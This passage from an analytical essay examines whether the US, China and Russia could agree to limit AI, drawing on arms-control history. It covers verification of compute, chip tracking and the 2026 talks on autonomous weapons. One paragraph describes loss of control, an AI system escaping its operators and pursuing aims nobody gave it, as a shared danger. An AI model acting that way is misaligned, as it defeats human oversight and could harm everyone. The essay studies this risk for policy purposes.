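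American officials had suspected the cheating for years but could not prove it. If a round of the game lasts a year and proof takes 20 years, then without a shared danger w must be about 0.97, so a government would have to value next year almost as much as this one. The United States did not restart its own programme when it learned the truth, which suggests that it had given up little.

**The ABM Treaty and SALT.** In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two missile defence sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. They later cut this to one site. Each government feared that if it built defences, the other would respond by building more missiles. A country with defences might also be tempted to strike first and use them against the other's weakened retaliation.

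An interim agreement from the same Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Satellites could count the silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors. But the agreement did not limit warheads per missile, and both sides added more. The US Senate never approved a successor, SALT II, although both governments largely kept to it until 1986. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk and admitted this in 1989. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences that the treaty forbade.

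New START, the last of these treaties, was signed in 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says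 US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody could win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to cutting their arsenals, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of America and Russia. A limit that suited two rivals for half a century thus became harder to renew when a third grew stronger, a problem left out of the two-player game.

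### Whether the sacrifices were real

Realists can reply that powers give up what they value least. This explains Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons well, but the limits on battleships poorly. It partly explains the limits on missile defence, since many American scientists doubted that the system would work and it had survived a 1969 Senate vote by the narrowest possible margin.

Realists make a subtler argument about nuclear missiles. Both superpowers would have kept enough warheads to destroy each other under any limit they seriously discussed, so the warheads they gave up added little to their security. That is probably true, but it also suggests that two governments could accept a cap on AI more easily if capability beyond it would bring them little. No cap would meet that condition if each new generation of models might bring a decisive advantage.

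The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the realists' strongest example. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids every other party from acquiring them. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no numerical targets or deadline, so it mainly limits other states. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it together during the Cold War because they shared an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. An AI treaty that mainly limited other countries is easier to imagine than one that caps American and Chinese models, but it would not be mutual restraint.

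### Dangers that could threaten both sides

Cost restrained the navies of 1922, and fear of nuclear war helped to restrain the superpowers. Several dangers could give rivals a shared interest in limiting AI, and they call for different limits.

Loss of control would mean an AI system escaping its operators' direction and pursuing aims nobody had given it. This comes closest to the d in the game, because the system could harm both rivals whichever of them built it. If the risk is 15 per cent, as Roussel and colleagues assume, the harm from a catastrophe would have to exceed 13, over four times the value of mutual restraint in the game, to push d above 2. Human extinction would easily exceed that, but a serious accident that engineers could contain might not. Leaders also have to believe in the danger, and experts disagree about it.

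Even a leader who believes that superintelligence could escape human control might race to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it regards as just as bad as losing control. A government that puts survival first would then build the dangerous system. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse that choice.

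Accidental escalation is easier for governments to recognise, because they have come close to it before. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. AI that recommends a response within seconds could leave no time for such a judgement. Rivals clearly share this danger, but it is mainly a reason for reliable hotlines and limits on use, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches. A state can also reduce its share of the risk without waiting for a treaty, which makes the danger easier to manage but a weaker reason to cap capabilities.

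Terrorist use is different again, because governments can respond by restricting everyone except themselves. The United States and China would both suffer if a small group used AI to make a new pathogen, so both have reason to secure powerful models and keep them from such groups. That shared interest leads to something like the NPT, but it gives states a reason to limit their own capabilities only if their own systems might leak. State hacking tools have leaked before, and the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017 used one stolen from the US National Security Agency.

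In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). This suggests that both see some danger worth discussing, but it is weak evidence that the danger is large enough to change their behaviour, since neither had to give anything up.

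### Deterrence instead of a treaty

Rivals might also hold back because they fear each other's response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes such a situation. It uses the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, attacking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that this dynamic may soon exist between major powers, and that they are not advocating attacks.

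In the game, if the threat of sabotage cut a lone racer's expected payoff by more than 2, restraint would be the better choice, even with no shared danger. The threat would also protect the restrained state, which could stop its rival instead of accepting a payoff of 0. In theory, this is an advantage over relying on trust.

The threat may be hard to use. Sabotage could escalate into open war, and it might only delay a project. Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran installed more. Governments could also bury or disperse their data centres. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack before they did, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but governments might disagree about which training run was a bid for dominance, so a state could bomb a project that its owner considered routine.

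*The Manhattan Trap* instead treats the same danger as a reason for a treaty. If a race for superintelligence would give rivals a reason to attack, both sides share the risk of war and have a further motive to agree on limits. The Cold War suggests that deterrence and treaties can work together. The superpowers already deterred each other before 1972, but they still negotiated limits because deterrence alone had not stopped them from building more weapons. A treaty on AI could support deterrence by settling which projects count as a threat. If fear of sabotage were enough without a treaty, Cremona would be right that no Digital Westphalia was coming, but the great powers would still be limiting their capabilities.

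## Whether limits on AI could be checked and enforced

Even if the United States and China both preferred a limit on AI to an unrestrained race, each would need to know whether the other was complying. If cheating can go unproven for years, as it did with Soviet biological weapons, a state benefits from cheating. Turning a shared interest into a treaty therefore depends on verification, the means of checking each other's compliance.

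### Seeing enough without exposing too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because the inspectors would learn too much. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by allowing such inspections.

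In their model, state B may arm in secret while state A watches. A rewards B for not arming, and stops if it catches B cheating. Each attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone soon knows. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the largest reward A can offer, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under A's punishment. Suppose λ is 10 per cent, k is 0.2, G is 10 and S is 2. Cheating then has an expected gain of 0.8, and B complies if A would catch at least one failed attempt in three. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, A has to catch at least seven in eight. A weapon that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer inspection.

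Inspection also has an upper limit, because beyond some level of access, A learns so much about B's defences that it would rather attack or outarm B than keep the deal. If A needs to catch one in three attempts to cheat, but the access B can safely allow would reveal only one in four, no deal is possible, even though a deal would benefit both. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection carried no such danger, some level of it would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that inspectors with unlimited access would notice every attempt to arm, which is more plausible for missile factories than for software.

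Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. So other governments could not be sure the programmes had ended, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors.

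### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than others. If the military version of a technology looks like the civilian one, inspectors need more access to tell them apart. If armies and businesses use the technology for many purposes, that access will show inspectors more secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

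| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material | Cyber weapons, drones and, they expect, AI |

Limits on long-range missiles are the easiest to check. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets still used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Limits on warships are harder to check because shipyards contain many other secrets, but intelligence services can recognise heavy guns and armour from outside. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Most states accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little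 about the rest of their armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but cannot accept them. The same model might summarise a company's contracts or an enemy's radio messages, and an inspector would have to study the software closely to tell which it was used for. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states can observe the effects of an action without seeing any code, but only after the damage is done.

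This forecast for AI is an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies but deliberately left out those, like electricity, that only improve other weapons. Much military AI does the same. The history of missiles shows that a technology can become easier to recognise. Most importantly, a treaty could limit hardware instead of software. Like nuclear material, AI chips can be made in only a few factories, and nobody can tell from outside what they are for. However, data centres are much more deeply embedded in the economy than uranium plants.

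### Chips, data centres and electricity

Most proposals for an AI treaty try to track the chips and what they compute, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm both that each party's declared computing is real and permitted, and that no party is doing large-scale computing it has not declared. Strong checks in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, because a cheater will exploit the weakest check.

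*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre, because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing chips. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Of about 20.2 million, the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million to an owner, and the paper estimates that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025, so a million would be plenty for a secret project if someone could gather them unnoticed.

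*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Shipping documents are easy to examine but also easy to forge. Site visits are effective but slow and expensive, and determined smugglers can deceive inspectors. A newer method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location, which shows the maximum distance the chip could be from the server. This method is cheap and reveals no secrets, but it works only once the chip is installed and connected, and a skilled opponent could interfere with it.

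The industry disagrees about how ready chip tracking is. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a proposed American law "potentially infeasible", but representatives of Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a congressman that they could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip was, not what it was computing. Tracking also suits a seller checking on foreign customers, but under a treaty Washington would have to let China check chips on American soil, and China would have to open its own factories.

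Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though they note that this figure comes from a single study. Smaller data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. They do not rule out that a government could hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

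Electricity records can reveal the large, constant load of AI training, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for rough detection, but found no published study of how often other work is mistaken for AI training. Power monitoring also requires the utility's help, which a cheating government could refuse.

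### Training records and deployed systems

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is doing. A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training, together with a record of the data. Inspectors can then repeat parts of the training and check whether they get the same result. A match is good evidence that the declared training took place, but it does not rule out other work on the same chips. To detect such work, inspectors could measure the power the chips draw or the data that pass between them, and compare the measurements with the work the owner declared.

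Ansari thinks proof of training still needs basic research. Programs that recognise AI training from a data centre's usage figures are more developed. They are 95 per cent accurate when the customer cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who try to mislead them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to check a data centre when the two sides do not trust the same chips, a problem that would matter a great deal between rivals. It covers whether the work that ran matches what was declared, but not whether the rules permit that work.

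Finished AI systems are harder to inspect than missiles. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable method for AI, because researchers cannot yet understand a model's inner workings well enough to convince all experts that it is safe. Inspectors can test how a model behaves, but a state might show them a different version from the one its army uses, or change the software after they leave.

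Some AI chips can protect the owner's secrets by running an inspector's test on a model without revealing the model to the inspector. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break current versions of this technology. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

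### Whether access can replace technology

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that those a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and proof of training, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips. For now, governments must mostly choose between intrusive methods that work, such as inspections, and methods that protect secrets but are not ready.

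Advocates of an AI treaty think governments can accept the intrusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off chips when inspectors cannot tell whether they are doing prohibited work, and inspectors would make sure the chips stay off. This answers Coe and Vaynman's problem well, because inspectors can easily see that a chip is off and an idle chip reveals few secrets, but the owner also loses the chips' civilian use.

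Advocates can also point out that attitudes to inspection have changed before. For most of the Cold War, the superpowers limited only weapons they could count from a distance, but the INF Treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites. They also told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker and colleagues think that an AI-assisted terrorist attack or a narrowly avoided crisis could make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors need to catch only enough violations to make cheating not worth the risk.

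Sceptics reply that access is what states are least willing to give. INF inspectors watched the destruction of a type of missile that neither side was keeping, and their inspections ended after a fixed period. AI inspectors would have to keep returning to working data centres, some of which might serve both companies and intelligence agencies. A rival could use the inspections to learn how to copy a leading model or where to aim a cyberattack. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that a shared wish for restraint would overcome this problem.

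Some sceptics also doubt that governments would act on what inspectors found. A government that has staked its reputation on a treaty may overlook violations to save it. The United States, for example, stayed in the ABM Treaty for years after the Soviet Union had built a radar that the treaty banned, though it may simply have thought the treaty was still worth having. The advocates' case depends on governments coming to fear AI more than they fear inspectors. Governments have made that shift with other weapons, but this doesn't guarantee that they will make it with AI in time.

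### Training, military use and computing limits

Limits on training are easier to check than limits on military use because training a leading model needs a large industrial site, whereas an army can run a finished one on far fewer chips. A small model may be enough for a narrow task such as recognising vehicles. Baker and colleagues therefore designed their methods for thousands of chips working for months, and do not claim that the methods would catch smaller uses. Many rules on military use also concern procedure. An inspector at a command post could see that the software had a button for human approval, but not whether officers would read the screen before pressing it in a war. Command posts also hold many secrets, so states would find it hard to agree on such visits.

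A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which rules apply, such as the AI Act's 10²⁵ training operations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, four proposals for international agreements would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Satellites might miss a site with up to about 10,000 H100 chips, even if nobody deliberately concealed it. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a site would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. A low limit therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller sites than a high one does.

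More efficient training would also make limits harder to enforce. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, training that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in four years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of the system to fail. Domestic regulators also have the opposite problem. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer exceptional.

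Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. A limit on training does not cover this, or some ways of improving an existing model that need little computing. Governments could instead limit the total number of chips in use. That would restrict a state that wanted to run millions of copies of a model, but would barely affect one that wanted a few copies for its military commanders.

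Baker and colleagues conclude that no treaty could keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others have those models. Limits on making chips could extend that time, but at a high cost to everyone who uses chips.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a pause between two leading powers might last. In one example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret effort could close the same gap in less than six months. The leader then has less time to respond and needs better, more expensive monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring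 extends the pause to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause. Gan's payoffs are assumptions, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict when such a pause would fail. Gan also counts the expense of monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, and including those secrets would make the pause harder to sustain.

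### Making violations costly

The simplest punishment for cheating is to resume whatever the treaty had stopped, which needs no court or outside help. But if both governments signed because they feared losing control of AI, racing again would bring that danger back, so a cheater might doubt that its rival would do it. Smaller penalties are more credible. Baker and colleagues suggest that when evidence is unclear, inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then search a particular site, and then demand a temporary shutdown. For serious violations, they list sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks.

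Parties to a treaty will also want a lawful way to leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments may change their minds about AI's risks faster than they do on other subjects, and that a government with no lawful exit is more likely to cheat. But an easy exit makes a treaty less reassuring, because a state could prepare in secret, withdraw and then race ahead. A notice period would help if inspectors kept their access until it ended.

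The United States can also use its control over chips as a threat, but it can only threaten to withhold what it still sells. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. One would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passes, Washington could offer to lift the ban in return for Chinese compliance, but could no longer threaten to impose it. Only the United States has this leverage, because China cannot cut off America's supply of Nvidia chips.

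Engineers could in theory build chips that slow down or stop unless their owner regularly renews a licence. Ansari expects many states to reject chips that a foreign government could shut down. Several governments could control the shutdown jointly, but nobody has worked out the details. If both great powers could veto a shutdown, neither could use it to punish the other. If neither had a veto, they would have to trust other governments with control over their most important computers.

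An AI agreement would also have no obvious outside guarantor, as the Peace of Westphalia had in France and Sweden after 1648. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but leaves punishment to states, mainly by reporting violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. The countries that supply the chip industry have more practical power. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines from a violator, and Taiwan and South Korea could withhold chips and memory. But all three depend on the United States for their security, so China would have little reason to expect them to punish the United States.

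## What the great powers have accepted and refused on military AI

Nearly all the diplomacy on military AI has concerned its use, mostly whether a machine may choose whom to kill, even though limits on use are harder to check than limits on training. These talks test Cremona's claim directly, because they show how the United States, China and Russia respond when other governments propose a limit.

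### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Warships have carried autonomous guns to shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980, but AI makes it possible to build cheap drones that recognise people and vehicles. States discuss such weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

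One existing CCW limit counts against Cremona. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning the use of lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. The US Army cancelled a laser project the same month, and the United States, China and Russia all joined the protocol. But realists can fairly say that the great powers gave up little, because the protocol restricts use and transfer but not possession, and armies can still attack enemy soldiers with other weapons.

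Autonomous weapons matter more to armies, and the talks on them, which began in 2014, have been much slower. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations document. The experts met for 30 days over three years and agreed on a report in early September 2026.

According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the UN documents, the report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. This description excludes weapons for which the attack's planner has chosen the specific target and time. States should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, suitably limit the types of target and the area and length of an operation, and be able to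 switch the weapons off where feasible. States remain responsible for what the weapons do.

The experts agreed on no new prohibition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that they had only confirmed general principles of the existing laws of war. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Many states supported the ban on unpredictable weapons, but it was not in the final text. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

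### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. 日本時事新聞 describes three proposals. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of meetings to write a draft protocol within a year. A more moderate proposal allowed until 2028. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

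In its working paper, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, because ratification can take years. But if states can easily revise a document, they can also easily weaken it, which makes it less useful to a government that wants to know how its rival will fight.

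By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Some of these states had made no firm commitment. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the group's count for all countries, including those outside the CCW, was 130 supporters and only about a dozen opponents.

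Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and the decisive talks took place behind closed doors, so parts of the account rest on what delegates told others in the corridors. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and the other side began to take it apart:

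- **Thursday evening:** the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon:** a new draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework.
- **Friday night:** the majority gave up the firm promise of a protocol and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
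- **About 2 a.m. on Saturday:** the draft asked states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **3.30 a.m.:** "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly forced the last change. Its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The deleted phrase was almost exactly what UN Secretary-General António Guterres had requested. He had asked the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

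At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. The outcome was close to this position. The American delegate had asked for more time and more technical work "regardless of the words of a future mandate", according to the United Nations transcript. This suggests that Washington cared less about whether the mandate said "negotiate" than about keeping the outcome non-binding. Løvold says the United States helped weaken the text during the week, but attributes the final refusal to Russia. It is unclear whether Washington would have accepted "negotiate" if Moscow had.

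Under the new mandate, the experts will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027. They must write an instrument explaining how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which required only a list of elements for an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). But the experts also work by consensus, so the governments that refused to negotiate in 2026 can block a recommendation to adopt a protocol in 2028.

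### China's position

China's position differs from those of the United States and Russia. In 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, told the previous review conference that "countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", as the South China Morning Post reported. He also said China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority. In 2025 China told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature".

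China has not said what would make them mature. At the September 2026 meeting, its delegate supported new rules for emerging technologies but asked only for a plan of work that everyone could accept, according to a second United Nations transcript. China thus accepts binding rules in principle but has not asked to start talks on them.

In a 2018 paper, China listed five features of the unacceptable autonomous weapons it would ban. Such a weapon would be lethal, act without any human involvement throughout its mission, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and teach itself to do more than people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover few weapons that armies want. China could therefore support it and still build drones that choose their own targets, as long as an operator could recall them.

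Løvold mentions no Chinese objection in the final days of the conference. Since Russia and the United States were already resisting, China never had to show whether it would have accepted a negotiation. The great powers behaved differently, but none pressed for a binding limit.

Other military powers were also more cautious than the majority. India wanted the experts to continue their "deliberations" and warned against stigmatising new technology. Britain asked for a way forward with broad support. France said the mandate could be for negotiations but was willing to accept less. This fits the realist expectation that states with more to lose from a limit are less eager for one. However, Brazil and Pakistan also have large armies, and they wanted a clear decision.

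### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no government can block a resolution there. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they do make governments state a position. Its disarmament committee, where all UN members vote before the full Assembly does, passed one each autumn:

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
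|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The resolution of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

The United States changed its position in 2025 after a change of president, so the shift doesn't show that the government had learned anything new about the weapons. A future president could reverse it. But even the Biden administration, which voted for the 2024 resolution, preferred non-binding rules, and the resolution committed the United States only to further discussion.

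Supporters of a treaty could use their majority to negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. South Africa and South Korea disagree about how soon to negotiate, but both warned in September against splitting the talks. The Japanese article explains that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

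The landmine treaty supports both sides of this dispute. The United States never joined it but used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991, so a treaty may influence governments that refuse to sign. Then Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Members may therefore stay in a treaty without the great powers only while they feel safe.

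### The REAIM summits

A group of governments led by the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military AI, including software for intelligence and planning, and produce political declarations rather than treaties.

Support from the great powers has fallen as the declarations have become more specific. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" at The Hague in February 2023. The hosts had not invited Russia. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of 20 principles at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and the United States and China declined.

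The principles were mild. They affirmed that people are responsible for AI weapons and encouraged states to test their systems and train the soldiers who use them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind their adversaries. That fear explains well why a government would refuse a ban, but it explains less well why one would refuse to promise tests, which any careful army would want anyway. A government that objects to such a promise may dislike outside rules in general, or may worry that a modest declaration will lead to a stricter one.

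### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI and announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting included this statement in nearly the same words.

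The Lima statement limits how AI may be used, but it has no legal force and no means of verification. It covers the decision to launch but not the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, so a president could remain formally in control while relying on a machine's warning. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since no leader has an obvious reason to hand over that decision. Still, China has usually avoided nuclear talks with Washington, and a shared public text gives each side something to cite if the other changes course.

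Xi's state visit to Washington produced the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word. The American text uses "super intelligence" or "SI", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Washington promised the next exchange "by" November, and Beijing promised it "in" November.

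Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel with no agreed threshold could fail when it is most needed, because a government whose own system malfunctioned would be tempted to decide that the incident did not qualify.

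Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He said that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments confirmed this, it would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

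The official Chinese account does not confirm it. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. Xinhua does say that the leaders agreed on an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations, so Chinese officials were willing to report agreements.

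Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more definite than it was, or the leaders may have discussed military decisions in terms that Beijing preferred not to publish. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that phrase is too vague to show which explanation is right. Without a common text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the understanding.

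Bessent's wording also varied. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could satisfy the later version by having a general order an attack and then letting thousands of drones choose their own targets. The earlier version would require someone to take part in every strike.

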